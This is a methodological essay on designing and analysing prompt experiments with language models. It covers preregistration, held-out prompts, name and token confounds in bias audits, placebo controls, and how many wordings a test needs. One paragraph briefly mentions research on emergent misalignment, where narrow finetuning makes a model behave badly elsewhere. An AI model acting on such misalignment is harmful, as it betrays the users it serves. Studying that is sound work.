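A preregistration is a public record of the hypothesis, design and analysis, made before the researcher sees the data. Sites such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted store and date these records. The economist John Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration helps when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that researchers should have to commit to a plan precisely because it is so easy to search for a result. She offers a template for model experiments, as do Thomas and colleagues. The table below combines the templates' main fields and applies them to the hypothetical politeness study.

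| What to fix | Entry for the politeness study |
|---|---|
| Claim | The target quantity, the predicted direction, the 2-point threshold and the rule for deciding |
| Models | Exact version names, the service that runs them and the dates of access |
| Sampling settings | Temperature where the service allows it, maximum length of reply, five runs per prompt |
| Wordings | The full text of all 40 phrases, or the rule and random seed that generate them |
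| Exclusions | Count refusals as wrong; rerun an unreadable reply once, then count it as wrong |
| Scoring | The exact rule for reading the chosen option; for a model used as grader, its version and prompt |
| Main analysis | The difference for each question, averaged, with errors that allow for repeated questions |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 600 questions, with no look at accuracy before then |
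| Earlier attempts | Every phrase and model already tried, and what happened |

The stopping rule matters because a tester who checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 will get false positives much more often than 5% of the time. The version name matters because a company may sell several successive models under one label. Vaccaro gives the example of writing "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4".

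Even a detailed plan may need to change. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, tested how persona prompts affect programming. They had registered a temperature setting that both of their models rejected, so they signed an amendment before the main run. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the registered rule for reading answers discarded valid replies to four questions. The paper reports all 18 tests under both the registered rule and a corrected one, and only one verdict changes. Reporting both is a good way to handle a mistake because readers can see how much the correction mattered.

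Some plans are stricter. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) required that any recorded deviation downgrade every claim to "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study. This rule prevents researchers from explaining away deviations, but it treats trivial and serious deviations alike.

A check that the model received the altered prompt is also worth registering. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of whether background information in the prompt improves speech transcription, includes such a check. Without one, a null result might only mean that the software dropped the extra text.

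### Keeping some prompts unseen

Registration forms usually ask whether the researcher has already collected data. This question is awkward in prompt research because the researcher has often been experimenting with the same model for weeks. Vaccaro's template therefore asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. Trying 15 wordings is legitimate, but the researcher may have kept one because it gave the expected answer. Disclosing the earlier attempts alerts readers to this possible selection but doesn't correct for it.

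Before testing anything, the researcher writes a large pool of wordings and tasks by a fixed rule and sets part of it aside at random as held-out prompts. The researcher can explore the rest without restriction. Once the hypothesis and analysis are final, the researcher registers them and runs the held-out prompts once. Repeating an explored prompt doesn't count as a new test of the general claim, and a light paraphrase of it barely does. If the claim covers many kinds of task, the held-out set needs tasks that don't appear in the exploration set.

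Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, took roughly this approach to test whether sales language in a software tool's description makes a model more likely to choose it. Wang held out three of 14 application areas at random, ran the main preregistered analysis on the other 11, and then tested the three held-out areas once. Four kinds of praise together had raised the rate at which two small OpenAI models chose a tool by 44 and 43 percentage points. In the held-out areas, the increases were 35 and 31 points.

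No single kind of praise had a significant effect in the sealed areas after correction for multiple tests, although superlatives alone had earlier added 31 and 39 points. This is only weak evidence that single phrases do nothing, because the sealed set was too small to reliably detect effects below about 16 to 26 points. A researcher who holds out too little data can't confirm or reject much.

Betley and colleagues (2025) used two sets of questions to study emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere. According to *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which reuses the questions, 24 appeared in the first main plot, and another 48 were preregistered and covered a wider range of topics. Having both sets lets readers check whether a result depends on the questions featured in the plot.

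Thomas and colleagues propose holding out the model. The researcher registers a complete procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the procedure on the first qualifying model released afterwards. This prevents the researcher from tuning the prompt on the test model, which does not exist yet. The median wait for a qualifying model would have been about ten days. They tried 11 set-ups, some deliberately slanted, on tasks where the true effect was zero. In one task, a model had to say on which of two days somebody ate fewer calories. A set-up counted as a successful hack if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, when the true figure was about 50%. Of 44 such hacks, 32 failed on the next model. In a second task, 17 of 23 failed. In the preregistered part of the study, 6 of 7 failed.

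However, the 53% threshold was low. With 100 pairs of days, a model choosing at random would reach it in about 31% of attempts and miss it in about 69%, close to the 73% of hacks that Thomas and colleagues saw fail on the next model. Many of the hacks the method blocked may therefore have been noise, which testing the same model on new questions could also have exposed. Testing on the next model also changes what is being measured. If politeness helps one model but not its successor, the original claim may still be true of the first, so a researcher interested in a particular model needs held-out prompts for that model.

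### How researchers have used it

Preregistration was rare in language technology until recently. van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned it, two of which shared their own preregistration. They drafted preregistration questions for the field about hypotheses, parameter settings, data and analysis, and argued for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish whatever the result. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) gave arguments for and against, drawing on a similar debate in epidemiology, where researchers also mostly analyse data.

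By 2026 preregistered experiments on models were easy to find, and some reported failed predictions. *Not One Belief* (2026) predicted that a model would state more confidence in its answer after a user tried to mislead it, but its stated confidence fell. A second prediction also missed its registered threshold. The paper reports both failures and labels nearly everything else exploratory. The first registered hypothesis in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) also failed, and the paper lists several changes to the analysis, some made after a first look at the results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) registered four predictions about how prompts shift a model's political stance, along with the rival prediction that the stance would hardly move.

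Researchers use the word "preregistered" for records of very different strength. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), it refers to a time-stamped file in the project's own records. Wang's plan was likewise a dated entry in the project's own repository. Such records help an honest researcher keep track of what was planned, but they give outsiders less assurance than a record held by someone else.

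Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies of people report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if registration prevents selective reporting, but researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

### What registration leaves unsolved

Registering a prediction does not remove confounds from the prompts. Salomon and colleagues predicted that giving Claude Opus the persona of Ron, a minimalist engineer, would not make its replies longer, and the replies were 30% shorter than without a persona. But Ron's description mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', so the model may have been following that sentence as an instruction, without inferring anything from Ron's character. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two explanations.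 Running the same prompts on more models would not separate them either.

A plan can also commit a researcher to a poor analysis. Using their registered analysis, Salomon and colleagues found that the personas affected the correctness of the code differently in the two models, with a p-value of about 0.00000004. That analysis assumed that a persona has the same effect on every programming task. When they reanalyzed the same replies and allowed for differences among the 12 tasks, the p-value rose to 0.12, which is much more believable.

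Often several analyses are equally defensible, and a plan picks one of them. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) point out that if valid analyses lead to different conclusions, a researcher who registers only one has blindly committed to its conclusion. They suggest registering the whole set instead.

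## Changing one feature and nothing else

A name suggests several things at once, even when a tester assigns it at random. If two welfare applications differ only in the names Emily and Latoya, a reader may take Latoya to be Black, but also younger, poorer or less educated. Random assignment cannot show which of these impressions changed the decision.

### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define the condition that such a test has to meet. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything in the background, so that only beliefs about the attribute under study differ. If Z is the version of the text (0 or 1) and B is a reader's beliefs about the background, the condition is

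B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every reader.

If the condition fails, the text can affect the answer through the background beliefs as well as through the attribute. The measured difference may then be larger or smaller than the effect the researcher wanted to estimate, or even have the opposite sign.

In their main example, a 2015 survey, they asked 3,080 Americans whether to use force against an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some people read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. They also answered questions about what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. These questions were placebo tests like Simonsohn's, since the label should not have changed the answers, but it changed all of them. People who read "democracy" pictured a richer, more Christian country that was more likely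 to be an American ally, as real democracies tend to be.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Asking people to treat the scenario as abstract did almost nothing. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences in those attributes and in closely related ones, but not in region, wealth, religion, race or oil. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy. A gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy, and either he dies and the army takes over, or he survives and the country stays democratic. All the versions led to the same broad conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy. A failed placebo test therefore leaves another explanation open but doesn't prove a finding wrong.

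It is hard to invent a story in which chance decides somebody's race, so studies of names usually have to state more details instead. In a welfare experiment with names such as Emily and Latoya, Dafoe and colleagues added a rating of the applicant as a worker, either "Poor" or "Excellent". This narrowed the differences in what people assumed about her work history and criminal convictions, but they still made different assumptions about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

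Extra details can also strengthen an unintended inference. If the survey had placed the unnamed country in the Middle East, "not a democracy" would have suggested a Muslim country even more strongly, because the two go together more closely there than worldwide.

### What names signal to people

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used New York birth records to separate race from class. About 92% of boys with either the name DaQuan or Jabari had Black mothers, but only 12.8% of DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of Jabaris'. Gaddis then asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various names. They identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names were typical of the least educated mothers, and 59.5% when they were typical of the most educated.

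A tester who chooses the names that people most reliably recognise as Black will tend to choose names from less educated families, which makes the class difference larger. Surnames also affect recognition. People identified Black first names correctly 75% of the time without a surname, 82.5% with a typically Black surname and 66.5% with a typically White one. Gaddis looked at 89 studies that sent out applications or enquiries under different names and found that only 17.5% had tested how people perceived the names.

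People infer social class from names. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents, who generally assumed that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with typically White names. When one survey stated the person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class, although the gap was much smaller if the degree came from an Ivy League university. Names also suggest age. In *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) tested 228 names and found that most gave a strong impression of age, and that people were much more likely to assume that someone with an older-sounding name was White. Their guesses about age matched the names' real average birth years poorly, so a tester can't rely on birth records to choose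 names that seem equally old.

Researchers disagree about how much the social class a name suggests affects the results of experiments that use names to signal race. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) found that White names drew 50% more callbacks from employers than Black names, and saw little evidence that employers were inferring social class. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (Butler and Homola, 2017) found no evidence that politicians responded to the class information in names. But *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (Landgrave and Weller, 2022) found that state legislators' reply rates were related to the class a name suggested, even among names of the same race.

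The disagreement may have arisen because Butler and Homola measured class from public records, while Landgrave and Weller asked people what the names suggested. The second method seems better, since a reader can react only to the impression a name gives. Testers can get these impressions from the public database in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023), which has ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and of 26 other characteristics for 336 of them.

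### Tokens and frequency

Names also differ in ways that affect a model but that a human reader would hardly notice. A model's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". Common names are more likely to be single tokens, and they usually appear more often in the model's training data.

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested whether the number of tokens in a name matters separately from race and gender. They put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should make no difference. For each name, they recorded how often the model BERT chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent". They then checked whether these patterns of errors could distinguish two groups of names. The patterns usually did so almost perfectly, both for names of different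 races with the same number of tokens and for names of the same race and gender with different numbers of tokens. The results for two other models were weaker. All three models are primitive by today's standards, and a difference in the pattern of errors doesn't show that either group fares worse. But the study established that token count can be a confound in its own right.

The imbalance persists in newer tokenizers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 12 of them using first names from Florida's voter register. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear demographic association, 17.6% of Black-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 47.2% of White-associated names. The odds of being a single token were thus about 0.24 times as high for Black-associated names as for White-associated names, and 0.42 times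 as high after adjustment for the name's length, gender and frequency among voters. These factors therefore explain only part of the gap. Tests of gender have the same problem, because the adjusted odds were 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's.

Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names to test whether splitting a name into several tokens matters inside a model. The names in each pair had the same race and gender associations and were similar in length and frequency, but one was a single token and the other was two or three. Partway through the models' calculations, the probabilities of words such as "excellent" and "promising" differed systematically between the two kinds of name. They do not claim that the split causes the difference. Their measure of a name's frequency came from Florida voters and is only a rough guide to its frequency in training text, which they could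 not observe.

Whether a tester should remove these differences depends on the claim. Somebody auditing a hiring tool wants to know whether applicants called Lakisha get lower scores, regardless of whether race or tokenization is the cause. Matching names on tokens could hide some of the harm. But a researcher who claims that the model responds to race needs names with similar token counts, checked separately for each model. The number of first names that are single tokens ranged from 4,998 in DeepSeek's tokenizer to 20,020 in Aya's, and only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12.

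### Comparing different cues for the same group

If each cue brings its own confounds, different cues for the same group may give different results. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests to three models using four cues for race, which allows a direct comparison. They put two of the cues, a first name and a plain statement of race, in a short note before the request, such as "User name is Tyrone". For the third, dialect, they rewrote the request itself in African American English. For the fourth, they placed an earlier conversation by a Black or White user before the request.

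They first calculated how far each cue shifted the answer to each prompt:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without any cue

For yes-or-no questions, the average answer is the share of yeses. Each cue has a list of shifts, one for each prompt. Tonneau and colleagues calculated Pearson's correlation between pairs of these lists and averaged the results over the three models. The correlation is 1 if the shifts in one list rise and fall exactly in step with those in the other, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship.

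The correlation averaged about 0.98 when the cue was the same and the race differed, compared with about 0.66 when the race was the same and the cue differed. The table gives more detailed averages.

| Shifts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, name and plain statement | 0.84 |
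| Same race, conversation and another cue | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and another cue | 0.49 |
| Black and White, both by name or both by conversation | 0.99 |
| Black and White, both by plain statement | 0.89 |

It would be easy to read 0.98 as evidence that the models treated Black and White users almost equally, but a correlation can't show that. Suppose a model gives these salary recommendations:

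| | Engineer | Nurse | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | $120,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| White name | $123,000 | $81,000 | $60,000 |
| Black name | $121,000 | $79,000 | $58,000 |

The White name shifts the three recommended salaries by +$3,000, +$1,000 and $0, and the Black name shifts them by +$1,000, −$1,000 and −$2,000. The model recommends $2,000 less to the Black user for every job, but because that gap is constant, the correlation between the two sets of shifts is 1. Correlation measures whether two cues affect the same prompts in the same pattern, so a tester who wants to measure average bias has to compare the average shifts.

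Two cues could affect different prompts and still produce the same average gap, so a low correlation between cues doesn't prove that their average gaps differ. Tonneau and colleagues therefore compared the averages as well, and found the reversals of direction described earlier. They also counted how often a single cue gave a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of cues for the same model and task. This happened in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender, although the majority isn't necessarily right.

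The researchers conclude that the way a prompt signals identity affects the answers more than the identity does. This is true of their prompts, but the design almost guarantees it. Two prompts with different names differ by one word, while a prompt with a name and a prompt with an earlier conversation differ by hundreds. An unrelated conversation might have shifted the answers just as much. The researchers also calculate every shift for a given prompt by subtracting the same no-cue answer, so chance variation in that answer tends to raise all the correlations.

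Lists with few names in common produced nearly the same pattern of shifts (0.99), so a second list of names is a weak check on the first, and a different kind of cue is a much better one.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues about the user in seven models, using about 10.5 million responses. Four of the cues gave either the user's name or an explicit statement of their age, gender or race, in either the user's message or the system prompt (the background instructions that come before a conversation). The other two were earlier conversations, either by real people or generated by a model. The results for different cues were highly correlated overall, but the choice of cue changed which groups appeared to receive different answers. Explicit statements generally produced larger differences than subtler cues.

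The high correlations are consistent with the 0.66, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the models' results rather than the shifts from a baseline. If a model tells nearly everyone with a certain symptom to see a doctor, the results for that question will be similar across all the cues, whatever effect the cues have.

### Building a cleaner comparison

Before running the test, the tester should list everything the edit changes. For a name, the list includes the race, gender, class, age and nationality it suggests, as well as its familiarity, length, token count and frequency. For a polite phrase or a persona, the list includes the extra length and any instruction hidden in the wording.

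The next step is to match the prompts on as many other features as possible. Researchers can choose names with the same number of tokens and a similar frequency, and can often keep surnames constant. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a test of automated decisions about hiring, loans and medical urgency, uses the same surnames for men and women within each race, so comparisons by gender mostly change only the first name. Researchers can also include relevant facts such as education in the prompt, although the Latoya experiment shows that this controls only for those facts and closely related ones.

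Some unintended differences will remain, so researchers use several kinds of cue. If a name, a dialect and a plain statement all shift the answers in the same direction, a confound specific to one of them can't explain the whole result. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues, because a pooled average can hide a cue that shifts the answers in the opposite direction.

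The tester should also add placebo features, which are changes of a similar size with no relevant meaning. For a one-sentence instruction, the placebo might be an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the two sentences change the answers equally, the instruction's meaning probably isn't responsible.

It is hard to write a placebo instruction that has no effect of its own. To test the effect of asking a model to reason step by step, Morla and colleagues wrote a control instruction of almost the same length (107 characters against 101). The instruction was to use only the information in the profile and "apply the stated criteria uniformly". This controls for length, but in a study of discrimination, an instruction to treat everyone uniformly could itself change the outcome. An irrelevant sentence would avoid that problem but might distract the model. Testing several placebos shows how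 much the answers depend on which one is used.

### Checking how the model reads the cue

A perception check tests whether a cue signals what the tester intended and whether it signals anything else. For AgentFairBench, ten volunteers and four models rated each of the 30 full names on its own. Both people and models identified the intended race every time. But the volunteers also found the Black names less familiar, rated 56% of them as lower in social status, compared with none of the White names, and assumed 95% of the Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad. Morla and colleagues therefore attribute any gap to everything the name suggests, and don't interpret results for the Hispanic names as effects of race.

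The volunteers rated the Black names easiest to pronounce, although the researchers had expected the White names to be easiest. Pronunciation could therefore help explain the low hiring scores they had found for White men's names. When the researchers removed the names with the hardest surname, White men still scored lowest in three of the four cases, which is some evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

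The perfect scores for race seem to conflict with Tonneau and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.2 recognised typically Black names in at most 36% of cases, but the two checks differed in important ways. AgentFairBench showed full names, such as Lakisha Washington, on their own. Tonneau and colleagues used only first names, placed them in a full request for advice, and let the model answer "Unknown".

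A tester should therefore run the perception check on the full prompts from the main experiment, with "unknown" as an option. The check should also use the model under test, because models can perceive names differently. In the AgentFairBench check, one model rated 93% of the Black names as lower in status, and another rated none of them that way.

### Repairing a flawed comparison

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an expert persona improves accuracy, and compares prompts that begin "You are a careful expert." with prompts without that sentence. Accuracy is 70% without the sentence and 74% with it. The sentence adds 25 characters, assigns a role, mentions expertise and encourages care, and any of these could have caused the increase.

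A better design adds four more openings. The figures below are invented to show how the analysis works.

| Opening sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The library opens at ten. | 72% |
| You are a person. | 72% |
| You are an expert. | 72% |
| You are a careful person. | 74% |
| You are a careful expert. | 74% |

The sentence about the library is a placebo. Like both "careful" sentences, it has 25 characters, but the tester would still need to compare their token counts. In this example, replacing "person" with "expert" makes no difference, with or without "careful". Adding "careful" raises accuracy by 2 points in both cases. The other 2 points of the original 4-point gain appear with any opening sentence, even an irrelevant one. A tester who made only the original comparison would have wrongly attributed all 4 points to expertise.

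The tester still doesn't know whether "careful" works as part of a persona or as a plain instruction. Adding a prompt that begins "Answer the question with care." would help separate the two. A perception check might also reveal that the model doesn't read "expert" as expertise in the topic of the question, since the word doesn't specify a subject.

The placebo needs checking too. If the library sentence had lowered the model's accuracy to 66%, the expert persona would have appeared to add 8 points compared with the placebo. Comparing every opening with the prompt that has no opening would reveal this, as would a second placebo on a different topic.

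## Choosing how many wordings to test and how to analyse them

A result from one pair of prompts, even a carefully matched pair, may not hold for other wordings. Suppose a tester adds "Could you please" to a prompt, collects 500 replies with the phrase and 500 without it, and finds that the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 66%. The p-value is 0.049, which most researchers would call significant, and the result is some evidence that this phrase helps with this prompt. With 50,000 more replies, the tester would know the phrase's effect on this prompt almost exactly, but still wouldn't know whether "Would you kindly" or any other polite phrase has a similar effect.

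### Wordings as a random sample

Psychologists made the same mistake with words. Suppose an experiment times people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the analysis treats the participants, but not the words, as a sample from a larger population. If the chosen nouns happen to be easy, nearly every participant will read them faster, and recruiting more participants will only make the difference look more certain. In 1973 Herbert Clark named this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Statisticians call a factor "fixed" if the conclusions apply only to the items tested, and "random" if the items stand for a larger population.

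Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as intended, which means a rate of at least 50% for a test with a 5% threshold.

Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended the argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Studies of unconscious attitudes to race, for example, show participants photographs of particular Black and White people. The researchers want to draw conclusions about race, but seldom account for how the results might differ with other photographs. A study that compares only the names Emily and Lakisha has the same weakness, because it samples one name from each group.

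### How many wordings a test needs

Suppose a tester uses k wordings and collects n replies to each one with the feature and n without it. The standard error of the average effect is

SE = √[(τ² + s²) / k], where s² ≈ 2p(1 − p) / n

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across wordings, which measures heterogeneity. The sampling variance s² is the chance variation in the difference measured for one wording, and p is the typical share of correct answers.

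Take 20 wordings with 100 replies per version, a typical accuracy of 60%, and true effects that vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then s² is 0.0048, τ² is 0.0025, and the standard error is √(0.0073 / 20), or 1.9 points. If the average effect is 1 point, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +5 points. (With only 20 wordings, the interval extends 2.09 standard errors each way, slightly more than usual.)

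This test uses four times as many replies as the test of "Could you please", but its result looks much less impressive because the earlier interval left out τ. If τ is 5 points for that test too, the interval for the effect of politeness in general extends about 11.5 points either side of the 6-point estimate. A tester with a single pair can't estimate τ, because one difference gives no information about how much the differences vary from pair to pair.

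The next table shows the standard error for different ways of dividing 4,000 replies, with the same accuracy and the same τ.

| Wordings | Replies per version of each wording | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5.23 |
| 5 | 400 | 2.72 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.63 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.55 |

Chance variation in the replies contributes the same amount to every row, because it depends only on the total number of replies. The contribution from variation among wordings shrinks only when the tester adds wordings. If the tester keeps 20 wordings and collects ten times as many replies to each, the standard error falls from 1.9 to 1.2 points, and further replies cannot bring it below 1.1. Using 200 wordings instead, for the same money, would reduce it to 0.6.

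Collecting more replies to a single pair makes a false claim about the feature more likely. Suppose polite phrases have no effect on average, but the effects of individual phrases have a standard deviation of 5 points. About 30% of single pairs will give a significant result with 500 replies per version, and about 71% will with 5,000. Most of these results reflect real effects of the individual phrases, but it would be wrong to report them as effects of politeness.

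The formula also gives the power of a test, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For 80% power, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. To detect a 2-point effect under the same assumptions, a tester needs about 143 wordings with 100 replies per version, or 49 wordings even with unlimited replies. The 40 phrases in the politeness plan above would fall slightly short. But if the tester runs all 40 and limits the claim to them, τ drops out of the formula.

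A tester can calculate the interval without knowing τ. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-wording differences divided by √k, which already includes both the variation between wordings and the sampling noise. To estimate τ, the tester subtracts the sampling variance from the variance of the measured differences and takes the square root. In the example with 20 wordings, the measured differences would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, and chance alone would produce one of 6.9, so τ would be about √(8.5² − 6.9²), or roughly 5 points.

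τ is worth reporting because the average effect doesn't show how much the effect varies between wordings. If true effects are normally distributed with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 5 points, the feature lowers accuracy for about 42% of wordings.

### Pairing and clustering

The formula is for a paired design, in which the tester runs each wording both with and without the feature. Some wordings produce much higher accuracy than others, with or without the feature, and pairing cancels these differences. Suppose baseline accuracy varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points. A tester who adds the feature to 20 wordings and compares them with 20 different wordings that lack it gets a standard error of nearly 7 points. Running the same 20 wordings both ways reduces it to about 2 points.

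Replies to the same wording tend to be similar, like the answers about a single résumé in the earlier example, so the analysis also has to allow for this clustering. The simplest solution is to calculate one difference for each wording and run a paired t-test on those differences. Another is the cluster bootstrap, in which the tester draws k wordings at random from the k in the study, allowing repeats, and recalculates the effect using all the replies to the wordings drawn. The tester repeats this a couple of thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

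Most studies also use a sample of tasks, and combine every wording with every task. Replies that share a wording or a task then resemble each other, so clustering by wording alone is not enough for a claim about tasks in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommend a mixed model for this situation, which estimates the average effect along with the variation from wordings and tasks. The tester has to let both the baseline and the effect vary. Salomon and colleagues' reanalysis of their programming personas shows how much this can matter.

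### A test that allows for shared wordings

Some market researchers now ask language models to play shoppers and give opinions on products. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, found that two standard paired tests fail badly in these surveys. They invented 100 shoppers, such as a 59-year-old female professor with a high income, and had ten models play each one. The model read a sentence from a customer who wanted sneakers or boots, then said whether it, as the shopper, would be interested in the product. There were 50 paraphrases of the sneakers sentence and 25 of the boots sentence.

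To check the tests, Helm and Priebe split the 50 sentences about sneakers in half and compared the halves. Both halves described the same product, so a valid test should find a difference only 5% of the time. In the worst cases, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test found a difference more than 80% of the time.

The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer each half and calculates how often a fair coin would give a count at least that lopsided. The Wilcoxon test also takes into account how strong each preference is. Both treat the shoppers as independent, but every shopper saw the same sentences. If the sentences in one half happen to be more appealing, most shoppers will tend to prefer it. Helm and Priebe estimated that between 9% and 48% of the variation due to wording was shared by all the shoppers, depending on the model. (They couldn't estimate this for one model because it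 always answered yes.) Adding shoppers or replies made false positives more frequent.

A tester who tries five polite phrases on 600 questions can make the same mistake by counting the questions as 600 independent pieces of evidence. One unusually effective phrase can raise scores on many of the questions at once.

Helm and Priebe's alternative is a permutation test, which treats the wordings as the independent units. The tester first averages over shoppers to get one difference for each wording, then averages those differences. If the two messages are equally appealing, each wording's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The tester randomly keeps or flips the sign of each difference, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random averages that are at least as far from zero as the original average.

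This test needs more than five wordings to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Five differences have 32 possible patterns of signs. Even if all five differences have the same sign, two of the patterns (all positive and all negative) give an average as extreme as the real one, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. Helm and Priebe nonetheless report that the test reached significance in up to 67% of samples with five wordings. Either they used too few random flips to estimate the p-value well, or their code differs from the published description. With six wordings the lowest possible p-value is 0.03, and with 20 the limit no longer matters.

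Their advice on budgets agrees with the formula above. In simulations, the best allocation in nearly every setting had ten times as many wordings as shoppers or repeats. In the real data, with one Mistral model and 50 shoppers, the test detected a difference between sneakers and boots in 49% of samples when each shopper saw 5 wordings 20 times each, and in all samples when each saw 20 wordings 5 times each. Five wordings give only coarse p-values, which probably exaggerates the gain.

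Adding wordings helps less if they are nearly identical. The 50 sneakers sentences include both "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" and "I'd like to buy a new pair of sneakers", which together provide little more information than either alone. Others change the meaning, such as one that asks for running shoes. A better sample would vary the vocabulary, length and sentence structure by a stated rule, and someone would read each version to check that it still makes the same request.

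### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Helm and Priebe also found that the answer could depend on the model, as an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model preferred sneakers and a Qwen model of the same size preferred boots. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation in replies comes from the model, the prompt and chance. The researchers gave 12 models ten prompts asking for creative uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 replies to each prompt from each model, or 12,000 in all. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each reply.

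| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance differences between replies | 10.6% | 33.7% |

A third of the variation in the number of ideas was therefore due to chance, so comparing prompts using one reply each could easily mislead. Chance mattered less for originality, partly because each originality score was an average over all the ideas in a reply, typically dozens.

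Most of the 36.4% probably comes from prompts that asked for something different, so it doesn't show that models are very sensitive to superficial features. One prompt told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Originality under the four minor variations, which included a rewording and a version with typing errors, was about the same as under the basic prompt. A share of variance depends on which prompts a study includes, and if Haase and colleagues had tested only minor variations, the prompt's share would have been far smaller.

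The reported precision is misleading for the same reason. Haase and colleagues give an interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt's share of the variation in originality. They calculated it by resampling the replies within each combination of model and prompt, keeping the same ten prompts and 12 models. The interval shows how much the share might change with new replies to these prompts. The share could change far more with ten new prompts, so this is another case of Clark's fallacy, although the paper warns against a version of it.

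The combinations in the third row matter when generalising across models. The creative persona raised originality by about 2.1 standard deviations in Google's Gemma 3 and by about 0.5 in Meta's Llama 3.3, each compared with the model's own average. Adding wordings makes the estimate for one model more precise, but generalising to other language models also requires a sample of models. Several versions from one company are a poor sample because they are likely to behave alike.

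### School mathematics with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) shows how these choices can affect a headline result. The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics questions, and turned each into a template with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem, which gave them 50 new sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on these sets.

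Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models might have seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesised that language models of the time could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. Changing only the names made much less difference than changing the numbers.

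The variation in scores among the 50 sets, which they also thought striking, could be due to chance. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82% on the new questions, and its scores varied by around 15 points. At that average, a score on 100 independent questions has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 17 points by chance. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this argument in detail and finds that the observed variation was generally no larger than chance would produce.

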